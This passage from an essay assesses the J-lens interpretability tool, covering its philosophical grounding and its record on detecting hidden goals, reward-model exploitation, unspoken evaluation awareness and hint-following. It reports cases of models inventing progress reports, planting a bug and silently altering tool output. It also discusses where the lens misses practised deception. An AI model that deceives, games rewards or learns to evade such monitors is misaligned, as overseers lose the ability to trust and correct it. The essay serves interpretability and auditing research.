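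It is less clear what the information is about. In these trials, mentioning a concept put it in the readout almost as often as telling Claude to think about it. So "orange" in the readout might mean only that citrus fruits have come up.

When Claude was reading a list of words and had read only "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When all 80 words in a list belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readouts after the first few items, including words Claude had not yet read. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude represents the shared category through the vectors of its members. If so, "whale" in the readout carries the information that the list is about animals, but not that the list has mentioned a whale. The "whale" vector would meet Harding's information condition, but its label would be too specific.

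The use condition is hard to test because a direction can carry information about the input, and changing the activation along it can change the output, even though the model never uses that information. Makelov and colleagues found this interpretability illusion in MLP layers. Similarly, the soprano's sound carries a message and breaks the glass, but the message plays no part in breaking it.

Ablation is also weak evidence of use, for a related reason. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* reports Harding's criticism of iterative null space projection, in which researchers train a classifier to detect a property, remove the direction it relies on, and repeat. Harding argues that this method can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other contents that go along with it. Ablating a J-lens vector has the same problem. Removing "spider" also removes parts of overlapping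 directions, perhaps including "web" and "arachnid", so a drop in accuracy would be consistent with the model using any of these contents. Swaps are more informative because researchers can predict the particular wrong answer a swap should produce. But the legs question still can't distinguish "spider" from "arachnid", since all arachnids have eight legs.

Harding's conditions also apply to one task at a time. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French", Claude named the wrong language but still continued the passage in Spanish. At the tokens where they made the swap, the direction would count as representing the passage's language for the task of naming it, but not for the task of continuing the passage. *Representation in large language models* treats this dependence on the task as acceptable in practical work on particular tasks but best avoided in a general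 theory of representation. An auditor could accept it, because auditors usually want to know what a state contributed to a particular action.

### What would it be for "spider" to be wrong?

A readout can be wrong because researchers have mislabeled a direction. Harding's third condition concerns a different kind of mistake, in which the model's own state misrepresents its subject. If a direction is only a disposition to say "spider", this kind of mistake is impossible, because a disposition to say a word is neither true nor false.

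A state can be wrong only if it is supposed to get something right. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses Othello-GPT, a model of the board game Othello, as a case study. Researchers fitted probes to its activations that predict the contents of each square on the board. Each square is empty or holds a black or a white piece, so the rules of the game determine whether the state is correct. A word in a J-lens readout has no comparable test of correctness. "Spider" might identify the animal under discussion, or it might appear because spiders are related to the topic, in which case it could be irrelevant but not false.

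The legs prompt includes the question of which animal spins webs. We can describe Claude's answer after the swap as a mistake about the animal followed by a correct inference from that mistake. Harding and Shea look for this pattern. If a correct representation explains why a system succeeds, a misrepresentation should explain why and how it fails.

The researchers created the error in that experiment, but an error that the model makes by itself would be better evidence. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the country with the most pyramids. The answer is Khartoum, because Sudan has more pyramids than Egypt, but the model outputs "Cairo", and "Egypt" appears in the readout beforehand. Researchers could then swap "Egypt" for "Sudan". If the answer changed to "Khartoum", the "Egypt" direction would have represented the wrong country, and this would explain the wrong answer. A set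 of such cases would test the condition without relying on states that the model never produces.

Even natural errors can be interpreted in more than one way. Harvestmen have eight legs and look like spiders, but they aren't spiders and don't spin webs. If a description of a harvestman activates the "spider" direction, the direction might mean "spider" and be wrong about this animal, or it might mean "spider or harvestman" and be right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Both readings fit the animal's eight legs, but how the model uses the activation elsewhere might help distinguish them. If the model goes on to claim that the harvestman spins webs, the first reading explains that mistake and the second doesn't.

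Not everyone thinks a test for representation needs this condition. *Representation in large language models* drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success or failure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its own purposes, because it already requires belief-like states to be accurate and to affect behaviour. The condition is still useful for the J-lens, because it distinguishes a state that stands for the animal in question from a list of words associated with the topic.

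### Words that fit several meanings

The word attached to a direction can fail to show what the direction means, even when the direction seems to matter. Nanda and two colleagues found an example when they applied the J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens that express whole phrases. Three of these tokens, 什么意思, 是什么意思 and 是何含义, are ways of asking what something means. A fourth, 这句话, means "this sentence". They first noticed these tokens in the readout at the line break after lines of verse such as "the drummer boy marched in line,". The text looks like ordinary prose until the line break suggests that it is a poem or song. Shortly after these tokens appeared, "song" or "poem" appeared in the readout too.

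The team then looked for the tokens in other texts and found them common in crossword clues, tweets, wordplay and short unclear sentences, but much rarer in Wikipedia articles. When the team added text that clarified a sentence, the tokens became less prominent and the genre appeared earlier. Steering the model away from the tokens made it worse at resolving ambiguities.

This is more evidence about causes than most J-lens labels have, but it still fits several meanings. The state could mean that the sentence is ambiguous, or it could be closer to an instruction to work out what the sentence means. Nanda leans towards the view that the model is starting a procedure to resolve the ambiguity, but says the tokens might only indicate confusion or be a side effect of resolving it. Chinese web pages often quote a puzzling line and follow it with a question about its meaning, in almost these words.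 Because the lens includes effects on later tokens, it could simply be picking up a prediction that such a question will follow.

The steering results count against the idea that the state only predicts a question, because a prediction alone shouldn't help the model understand a pun. They don't settle whether the state means "this is ambiguous" or "work out what this means", and perhaps nothing does. Millikan holds that simple representations often describe and direct at once, as the bee's dance both indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. A state that registers ambiguity and thereby triggers further processing would be similar. The phrase "what does it mean" describes such a state loosely but doesn't translate it.

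The meaning of a word in a readout can also depend on what would follow it. "Absolutely" means "yes" when it stands alone, but at the start of a longer reply it strengthens whatever comes next, as in "absolutely not", a common answer to an accusation. A user of the J-lens demo on Neuronpedia asked a Qwen model about its alignment, that is, whether its goals fit those of the people it serves. "Absolutely" was prominent in the readout, although the model's reply contained "No". One reader concluded that the right question could lead Qwen to think of itself as a misaligned liar, but the word could also have been the start of "absolutely not".

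Another reader checked each layer and found mostly words of denial, followed by adverbs such as "honestly" and "unequivocally". "Yes" appeared only between about layers 45 and 52. This fits an emphatic denial better than a hidden confession, though the brief appearance of "yes" remains unexplained. A third reader suggested asking the opposite question. If "absolutely" expresses a definite answer, its opposite should replace it when the question is reversed, but if it expresses emphasis, it should appear in both cases. The position of the readout also matters, because the activation at the token "No" mainly prepares the next word. To see how the model arrived at "No", one has to look at the token before it.

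The third case comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who gave Claude the amino-acid sequence of a jellyfish protein that glows green. The input didn't describe what the protein does, but the readout showed its function. Gurnee and colleagues present this as Claude identifying the function from the raw sequence. A critic of the paper objects that the recognition occurs about five letters in, and that the opening, MSKGEELFT, is one of the most frequently reproduced sequences in biology. Claude may have memorized which protein starts this way. The example includes no unfamiliar protein and no mutated version with a different function.

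The objection is right that the example doesn't show Claude can infer what an unknown protein does. But a state that relies on memorization can still be about fluorescence. A biologist who recognised the opening of the sequence and remembered that the protein glows would clearly be thinking about fluorescence too. We can't tell from the label whether the state concerns the protein's glow, its identity, or the words that usually accompany this sequence in print.

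### Use across tasks

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "France" vector with the "China" vector in the same way in several prompts, Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. The "China" vector is defined by its effect on the word "China", but Claude answered with other words. On Millikan's account, a state gets its content from the condition under which the responses of its consumers (the processes that use it) succeed. Here several consumers respond differently, but their responses are all correct under the same condition, which is that the country in question is China.

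Each additional question also rules out alternatives. Mandarin is an official language of Singapore, which is also in Asia, so the answers about language and continent would fit Singapore as well as China, but the answer "Beijing" wouldn't. With enough varied questions, hardly anything but the country itself would fit all the answers. The direction's use across tasks is therefore evidence of its content, whereas the soprano's note breaking the glass is no evidence of what the words mean. Anyone who doubts the label has to explain why the answers agree.

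The best rival explanation is that the vector stands for everything Chinese, and that adding a general direction for capitals or languages produces the right word. Researchers could help rule this out by asking questions whose answers have no special association with China, such as whether the country is larger than Brazil. The answer is "no" for France and "yes" for China. If the swap also changed answers like this one, the later layers would be using the state as a representation of a country with a certain size.

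The swap also produces the kind of error that Harding's third condition requires. The prompt still contains "France", so the swapped activation misrepresents the text. Claude then gives the wrong answers we would expect if it had mistaken France for China.

The swap worked reliably only for countries, so it gives little support to labels in general. It also shows only what later layers do with the vector once researchers have inserted it, not that the model produces this state when a text is about China.

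### Evidence from the input side

Researchers have to vary the input to find out what a state carries information about. Gurnee and colleagues varied the dose in a prompt where a user reports having taken the painkiller Tylenol and says that all the pain is gone. With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, the readout at the word "is" showed "safely", "safe" and "maximum". With a dangerous dose of 8,000 mg, it showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The two prompts were otherwise identical, so the dose must be responsible for the change.

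This rules out the idea that "dangerous" appears whenever someone mentions medicine. It doesn't yet show that the state is about danger, because the larger number also makes a warning more likely in the reply. To separate these possibilities, the prompt could describe an 8,000 mg sip of water, which has the same number but no danger. Another prompt could keep the dangerous dose but ask for a reply of only "OK", which would make a written warning much less likely. The label would be much better supported if "dangerous" disappeared with the water and remained with the "OK" instruction.

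Researchers could do the same for "spider". The table lists some texts and shows, for each possible content, whether we would expect the direction to be strongly active.

| Text | The animal in question is a spider | Spiders are relevant to the topic | The word "spider" is likely to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The animal that spins webs has" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The wasp that hunts tarantulas has" | No | Yes | Possibly |
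| "Peter Parker is better known as" | No | No | Yes |
| A description of a spider, after an instruction never to use the word | Yes | Yes | No |

The J-lens label comes from the effect described in the last column. If the direction were active in the pattern of the first column, we would know that a direction found by its effect on a word also tracks a particular kind of animal. The pattern might differ between layers. For example, the direction could track the animal in the middle of the network and the next word near the end.

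Some evidence of this kind already exists for two-hop questions, where Gurnee and colleagues split probes found through inputs into two parts. Swaps along the J-space components succeeded, which suggests that directions found through outputs account for much of the effect of directions found through inputs. But these components make up only a small part of the probe, and the procedure may not select the vector for the concept's own name. Activations that imply China could thus contain effective J-lens vectors but little of the one labelled "China".

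Knowing which inputs produce a state can't settle what the state means without evidence about how the model uses it. In the jellyfish protein, replacing the glycine at position 67 prevents the glow but leaves the familiar start of the sequence unchanged. Suppose the words for fluorescence still appear in the readout for this mutant. The state might mean that the protein glows, which would be wrong, or that this is the famous jellyfish sequence, which would be nearly right. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the model what happens to the mutant under blue light, and then check whether removing the state changes the answer.

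## How often is the readout wrong, and what does it miss?

To find out how often a readout is wrong, researchers have to compare it with something they know independently, but nobody has a separate record of what a language model represents while it answers a question. Researchers therefore train models to have a hidden property, such as a secret goal, and test whether an interpretability tool reveals it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

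If the property is the same in every run, the tool only has to tell the trained model from an ordinary one. Picking out which runs have a property that varies from run to run is harder and closer to what an auditor needs. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the tool gives a random run with the property a higher score than a random run without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

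### Hints followed in silence

A commenter on Nanda's review tested the J-lens in this way on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using a ready-made lens from Neuronpedia. The model answered multiple-choice questions that are hard for it to check, such as counting problems and digit sums. Each prompt contained a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The model sometimes followed the hint and sometimes worked out the right answer anyway. The commenter discarded every run whose written reasoning mentioned the hint, so a reader couldn't identify the runs that relied on it by looking for a mention. Spotting the hint didn't help either, because every prompt contained one.

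The commenter used two phrasings of the hint to choose telltale words from the readout, such as "mysterious" and "suspicious", and then tested the list on 282 examples with three other phrasings. The lens had an AUC of 0.746 (95% confidence interval 0.685 to 0.802), compared with 0.690 for a simple classifier that only counted words in the prompts. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set before running the test, though this doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. *Probing Is Not Enough*, an Effective Altruism Forum article about the audit procedure behind the test, describes a rule that every gap or failed check should lead to a weaker claim. By that rule, nobody has yet shown that the lens is better than counting words for this purpose.

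As a control, the commenter removed the hints but kept the labels from the hinted versions. The model then had no hint to follow, so a detector that responds only to hint-following should score 0.5. The lens scored 0.591, with a confidence interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The interval excludes 0.5, although the commenter calls the result chance. The telltale words probably also respond to some property of the questions, such as difficulty, that makes the model more likely to follow a hint. If so, part of the 0.746 comes from the questions and not from the model's reliance on the hint.

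In a further check, removing the model's written reasoning from the input lowered the AUC to 0.620, while removing random stretches of text of the same length lowered it to just under 0.6. A probe fitted to the same activations reached only 0.612, so the lens may have found most of the relevant information at that layer, with no training on this task beyond the choice of words. Decoders trained to describe activations did much better on the full text, with AUCs from 0.843 to 0.911, but gave the same answer every time once the reasoning was removed.

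### Unspoken recognition of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers usually measure this recognition by counting how often the model writes that it is being tested, but the count can mislead. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. A lens that revealed unspoken recognition would catch the cases this count misses.

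Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model to test whether any current method can detect when a model believes it is being evaluated but doesn't say so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of evaluation and the sign from the model's written reasoning but kept the sign in its final answers. The sign therefore labels each run by whether the model believed it was being evaluated. The researchers built all their detectors on the original model, so the detectors couldn't learn what the sign meant.

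The label is good but imperfect. When the prompt said that this was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset where the researchers tried this. When the prompt said that it was an evaluation, the rate on a set of harmful requests rose from 5% to 94%. Without either statement, the sign appeared on nearly every question from two standard exams, but almost never in scenarios where the model acts as an agent with tools. In those scenarios, even telling the model about the evaluation made little difference. The sign's use also correlated with the original model's remarks about exam-like questions, but not with its remarks about the purpose of a request. The label therefore captures recognition of an exam better than it captures suspicion that a scenario is staged, and that suspicion is what mattered in the blackmail experiment.

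Donnelly and colleagues tried 22 ways of turning J-lens readouts into a score. Each score adds up the probabilities the lens gives to a list of words, such as words about evaluation, and some subtract the total for words about ordinary use or for unrelated words. The best readings came from just before the model began reasoning. The table gives AUCs at that position for two of the J-lens scores, the best of ten probes, and an activation oracle, which is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. WildChat contains real user conversations, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two datasets contain prompts for studying evaluation awareness.

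| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best J-lens score | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| J-lens score in Anthropic's style | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |
| Best probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The J-lens had the best median, but Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable, and the results support that conclusion. On Triggers, every method performed close to chance. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a detector can do well by picking up the format of the question. The 0.717 is also probably a little too high, because it comes from the best of 22 scores at the best of 11 positions, which the researchers could identify only after seeing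 the results.

The two J-lens scores use the same lens and activations, and differ only in which words they count and how they count them. That difference moved the median from almost chance to 0.717. An auditor without labelled runs can't know which word list to use.

A model might recognise a test only partway through its reasoning, and a lens reading taken before then would correctly show no recognition. But the prompts in this study contained fairly obvious cues, and real cases of hidden recognition may be subtler.

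### Predicting wrong answers

Researchers can also test a readout against whether the model's answer is correct, which requires no specially trained model. Braun and colleagues used their four directions for doubt, built from J-lens vectors, to predict when reasoning models would be wrong. They measured how strongly the activation at the end of the model's reasoning pointed towards doubt, then multiplied this by the average entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely it spread its probability over possible next words.

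Across three models and four benchmarks, the combined score predicted errors better than established methods. It still did so with length controlled, which matters because wrong answers tend to be longer. It also carried over to new tasks better than methods trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Because entropy is half of the score, these results don't measure the accuracy of the J-lens directions alone. The score also relies on a contrast between groups of doubtful and confident words, as does the best score for evaluation awareness. Auditors more often read the top words on the list one by one, and neither study measured how often those words are right.

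### Hidden goals and suspicious search results

Most of Anthropic's own tests involve the easier task of telling a model with a hidden property from one without it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to seek high scores from flawed reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. The model had learned that these programs give higher scores to responses with certain quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, and that it should include those quirks without telling the user why.

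They applied the lens at the start of the model's responses and found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words. The words appeared both on requests that touched on a quirk, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, and on unrelated ones, such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens did not show them in either case. Nanda is very impressed by this, because finding the goal had taken many researchers a while. But Nanda warns that training a model on a narrow subject can make it think about that subject all the time, which would make the goal easier to find than one acquired in ordinary training. The top words also included others such as "assistant", "bot" and "prompt", so someone who didn't already know the goal would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" and guess how they fit together.

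A second model was first trained on synthetic documents that describe ways to cheat on programming tasks. It then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally went through safety training. Gurnee and colleagues gave the version from each stage 40 ordinary programming requests and forced its response to begin with "I". At that word, "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and similar words were common in the readouts of all three versions but essentially absent from a normal model's readouts.

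The words were already common in the readout of the version trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat. An auditor who took them as a sign of cheating would have flagged that version. This might have been a useful early warning, or the readout might just have reflected what the documents were about. The auditor couldn't tell which from the lens alone.

The remaining cases come from audits of Claude, and nobody knows the right answer in them. In one, an auditing program invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about. Claude looked up recent interpretability research, and the program returned made-up results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Claude ignored these results and reported progress that it had invented. The readout taken within the search results contained "fake",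 "injection", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude left the results out because it took them for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model.

Nanda would not have thought of this explanation on first reading the transcript, and therefore regards the case as strong support for the lens as a source of ideas. The case is weaker support for the explanation itself, because Claude could have recognised the results as fake and still had another reason for inventing better news. Researchers could test the explanation by ablating these words at the search results and seeing whether Claude then reports those results.

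Other cases are similar. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to plant one, "panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" appeared at the verb "add". When it silently corrected a tool's wrong output, "hiding" and "secret" appeared. But these are selected successes, so they can't show how often the readout is wrong. To estimate that, researchers would also have to count how often such words appear when nothing is wrong.

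The blackmail scenario suggests that the readout could often be wrong about what Claude will do. Just before Claude's reply, the readout contained "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 unmodified runs. The words may still have matched what Claude was considering, or they may have reflected only the contents of the emails.

### Comparing tools for auditors

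Anthropic also compared automated auditing agents equipped with different tools. Besides the J-lens, these included sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions from a model's activations, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in sentences. Researchers train an NLA by having a second model reconstruct the activation from the description alone, and they reward the description only for information that helps the reconstruction.

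According to Nanda's review, agents with the J-lens did moderately better than those with sparse autoencoders. In some settings they did about as well as those with NLAs, although the J-lens takes much less computation. But the J-lens did much worse at finding cases of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, and cases where a model unexpectedly switches language. Nanda doesn't know whether the lens, the agents or the labels caused this, but notes that reward hacking is hard to express in one token, since "reward" alone is ambiguous. Both Nanda and Anthropic have reservations about the labels because NLAs helped to establish what had happened in each case, so an error in the NLAs could count as a mistake by the J-lens.

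The same problem affects another test in the paper, which found that the J-lens and NLAs tend to agree on when Claude recognises an evaluation. Nanda takes the agreement as some support for both methods, but points out that they both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, so they might share errors. If the J-lens indicated evaluation awareness in a run where the model hadn't mentioned any, Nanda would raise the probability of awareness by "a moderate amount".

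### Suggesting explanations and confirming them

Nanda concludes that the lens is clearly useful for generating hypotheses about why a model did something, but less useful for validating them. The detection results support this, and some arithmetic shows why the two uses differ so much.

A detector with an AUC of about 0.75 might flag 54% of runs that have some property and 20% of runs that don't. Suppose a developer uses it to monitor 10,000 runs, of which 100 have the property. It flags 54 of these and 1,980 of the others, so fewer than 3% of its flags are correct. Suppose instead that an investigator is studying a single strange run and gives a certain explanation a 50% chance of being true. A flag raises this to 73%, which makes the explanation worth testing but doesn't establish that it's true.

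When the readout is used to generate hypotheses, a wrong word does little harm as long as something else can catch the error. The investigator loses some time on it, but a right word may suggest an explanation that nobody had thought of. If the readout omits the right word, however, the investigator has nothing to follow up.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so for "black hole" it can at best show "black" and "hole" separately, as it showed "prompt" and "injection" in the audit. Adding the two vectors doesn't identify the phrase, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same sum.

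In August 2026, Gong, Huang and Wang introduced Concept Lens in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. The method first takes the highest-ranked words in an ordinary readout as possible beginnings of a concept. If "black" is one of them, the model receives the original prompt and completes a concept that starts with "black", which produces candidates such as "black hole".

The second step tests whether the activation matches each candidate. The researchers place the candidate in a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember the concept, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris". They record the activations on that sentence and subtract the usual activations there. What remains is a vector $v_C$ for the candidate $C$, which they adjust to the layer under study. They then compare its average effect on the output with that of the original activation $h$:

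$$\text{score}(C)\;\propto\;\cos\big(\text{norm}(J_\ell\,v_C),\;\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two effects point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A candidate therefore doesn't score well just because it is a common phrase.

To test whether the vectors preserve a concept's identity, the researchers split ordinary one-token words in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", and derived a vector from the pieces. In at least 98% of cases, this vector was closer to the original word's J-lens vector than to those of 499 other words. Averaging the vectors of the two pieces identified the right word at most 67% of the time.

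They then tested the whole method on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts that depend on an unstated concept of several tokens. Averaged over five open models, Concept Lens ranked the right concept in its top ten at some layer for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the J-lens, and for 54.5% when it started from the R-lens. An earlier Anthropic method, which uses a fixed list of concepts, did so for 21.7%. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, the second step ranked it in the top ten for 80–99% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. So most failures happened because the method never proposed the right concept.

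Concept Lens can show things that single words would obscure. The researchers gave a model two similar puzzles, one of which contradicted itself, and it answered both with "Noor is the youngest". The readout for the consistent puzzle contained "youngest person". The readout for the other contained "contradiction between the statements", which the answer didn't mention. But the candidates come partly from the prompt, so the method will tend to propose concepts that the prompt already suggests and is least likely to find one that would surprise an auditor.

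### Effects outside the J-space

When Gurnee and colleagues divided their concept vectors into a J-space component and a remainder, about 93% of the variance was in the remainder. The lens may miss less than 93% of what matters, because variance measures the size of an activation's components, and a large component may have little effect. Much of the remainder may be routine information. Most of the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds lie largely outside the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues report that these mostly concern grammar and bookkeeping.

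But the remainder does affect the output. Pranav Viswanath repeated the injected-thoughts experiment on Llama-70B, an open model, adding either the J-space component of a concept vector or the remainder. With the J-space component, the model reported the concept. With the remainder, it never did, but the probability of the concept's name rose by a factor of more than a billion (an increase of 21 in its natural logarithm). A word that started at one in a trillion would then have a probability of about one in 800, so the model could still fail to say it in every trial.

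An NLA identified the concept from the remainder almost every time, and identified no concepts in control runs with no injection or with random vectors. When Viswanath combined the J-space component of one concept with the remainder of another, the model reported only the first, while the NLA identified both. Someone who relied on the model's reports would therefore have missed a state that changed its predictions and that the NLA could read. Viswanath also found that the model's ability to report a concept rose smoothly as the J-space component included more J-lens vectors, so where the J-space ends depends partly on how many vectors researchers allow.

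These injections were artificial, and an added vector can be much stronger than anything the model produces on its own. Viswanath suggests repeating the test on natural activations, for example while a model tracks the length of a line. A higher probability for one word is also weaker evidence than a changed decision would be. On two-hop questions, the remainder seemed to affect Claude's answers mostly through the J-space. If so, the lens could still show the concept at a later layer.

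Information can also be absent from one position and available at another. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read long lists of unrelated words and applied the lens at each comma. However long the list became, only about six of the words read so far, mostly recent ones, appeared in the readout at any layer. But attention lets a model retrieve information from earlier positions, so the model may still be able to use a word that has disappeared from the latest readout.

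### Slight shifts across many words

Some properties of a response, such as being slightly too flattering or leaning towards one side of a political question, have no word of their own. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may have trouble showing an abstract concept that corresponds only diffusely to tokens, even if the model represents that concept as a single direction.

Suppose a direction raises the logits of 5,000 approving words by 0.5 each, and these words normally make up 10% of a model's output. Each word becomes at most 1.65 times as likely, which will rarely move it from the middle of a ranking of 100,000 tokens into the top ten. But their combined share of the output rises to about 15.5%, so a 200-word reply would contain about 31 approving words instead of 20. An auditor who looked only at the top of the readout would see nothing unusual, even though a reader might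 notice the difference in tone.

Researchers can recover such a shift by adding up the scores of many related words, as Donnelly and colleagues did for evaluation and Braun and colleagues did for doubt. But they have to know which words to add, so the lens then tests for a property they already suspect rather than revealing an unexpected one.

### Practised behaviour

Claude can break lines at the right width without any numbers in the readout, so a model can use information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens could also miss misaligned behaviour, which might no longer pass through the J-space once the model has practised it enough. A model that has to work out how to deceive a user may need to hold "trick" or "hidden" in a form that many later steps can use. If training rewarded the same deception thousands of times, the model could learn to go straight from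 the situation to the deceptive reply.

No one has yet trained a model until its misconduct vanished from the readout while the behaviour continued. An experiment on honesty may show something similar. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task. They didn't train its behaviour in the tasks themselves, but it became more honest there too. On a test where the instructions contain a hidden order to deceive, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Ablating the J-lens vectors of 63 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to only 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the model without this training, so much of the improvement survived. The researchers suggest that the remaining improvement depends on J-space words missing from their list or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

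To test how well the lens detects practised misconduct, developers could follow one model through training and record how often it misbehaves and how often the relevant words appear in the readout. If the words became rarer as the misconduct became more common, developers would know that the lens works better on new misconduct than on habitual misconduct.

### What a missing word shows

Suppose an auditor searches the readouts of a run for "manipulation" and related words and finds none. This is fairly good evidence that Claude was not about to mention manipulation, because the lens measures something close to that. It is weaker evidence that Claude wasn't using the concept, and almost no evidence against a habit of manipulating people or a slight tendency to do so.

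The detector from the earlier example flags 54% of runs with a property and 20% of those without it. If a run has a 50% chance of having the property before the check, that chance falls to about 37% when the detector doesn't flag it. Searching more layers and positions helps only somewhat, because a concept with no token of its own won't appear in any of them. A more sensitive search will also produce more false alarms.

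A concept's absence from the readout is stronger evidence if the auditor first confirms that the lens can show the concept in similar circumstances. For instance, to check whether a model recognized a test without saying so, an auditor could rerun the prompt with clues that make the test obvious. The clues should avoid words like "test" and "fake", since mentioning a concept can put it in the readout. If those words appear in the new readout, their absence from the original is evidence against the same kind of recognition there. If they don't appear, their absence from the original shows nothing.

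## Can the contents of the readout be called the model's thoughts?

"Fake" appeared in the J-lens readout when Claude Opus 4.5 read the made-up search results about Anthropic. It also appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to plant a bug in a codebase. The word would describe what Claude was reading in the first case and what Claude was planning to do in the second. Even if we call both readouts thoughts, we can't tell from the word alone what Claude thought.

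People use "thought" more or less strictly. In a modest sense, a system has a thought when it can report and reason with some information, and most of the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues concern this sense. A stricter sense also requires structure, because the thought that the dog bit the man differs from the thought that the man bit the dog. It may also require an attitude. A person can believe that a letter is fake, doubt it, suppose it for the sake of argument, or want it to be true, and these attitudes lead to very different actions.

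### From words to propositions

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that we can't understand an AI system just by finding out which concepts are active in it. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Philosophers call the content of a whole sentence a proposition. Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system might believe that lenders often refuse loans to a certain group, or have this as a goal. Believing, wanting and supposing are called propositional attitudes.

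Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A J-lens readout at the same moment might contain "queen", "win" and "attack". It would not separate the goal from the judgement or show how confident the program was. The lens divides 100% among all tokens, including related ones such as "fake", "fraud" and "false", so a 30% share for "fake" doesn't mean that the model is 30% confident that something is fake.

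Suppose a text states that Greg lives in Italy and Ann lives in France. A list of both names and both countries would look the same if Greg and Ann had swapped homes, so it doesn't show who lives where. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024) that recovers such pairs from a model's activations. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name goes with which country. The pairing works because the activations for a name and its country have matching values in one part of activation space. These values aren't words, so the J-lens has no vectors for them, and the readout can miss structure that is in the model.

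In a commentary that Anthropic invited, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study AI consciousness, raise a similar possibility. A model might have one representation for a dog that does something and another for a dog that something happens to, and the J-lens could show "dog" for both.

Structure can also come from the way later layers use a word. In the prompt about webs, the later layers need only one fact about the animal, so "spider" alone can mean "the animal is a spider". When Claude had to repeat or switch its last choice, "switch" worked as a decision because the later layers combined it with the history of choices. Chalmers allows for such cases by including maps and other representations that aren't built like sentences, as long as they can be true or false. So a single word in the readout doesn't rule out a complete thought in the model, but the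 reader has to infer the rest of the thought, which is risky in an unfamiliar case.

### What would make "fake" a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, sets four standards for something inside a model that marks claims as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. For "fake" in the search results, accuracy would require the direction to be strongly active for results that Claude has good reason to consider fabricated, and weakly active for genuine ones. Coherence would require it to follow the meaning of a sentence, so that "these results are fake" and "these results aren't genuine" have the same effect on it, and "these results aren't fake" has the opposite effect. Uniformity would require the same direction to work for emails, test scores and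 legal documents too. Use would require it to guide what Claude writes.

The J-lens would probably do worst on coherence. Mentioning a concept can put it in the readout, so "fake" might appear even when a sentence denies that the results are fake. Herrmann and Levinstein report a similar weakness in earlier probes for belief. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the researchers added sentences with "not", even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had presumably picked up a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

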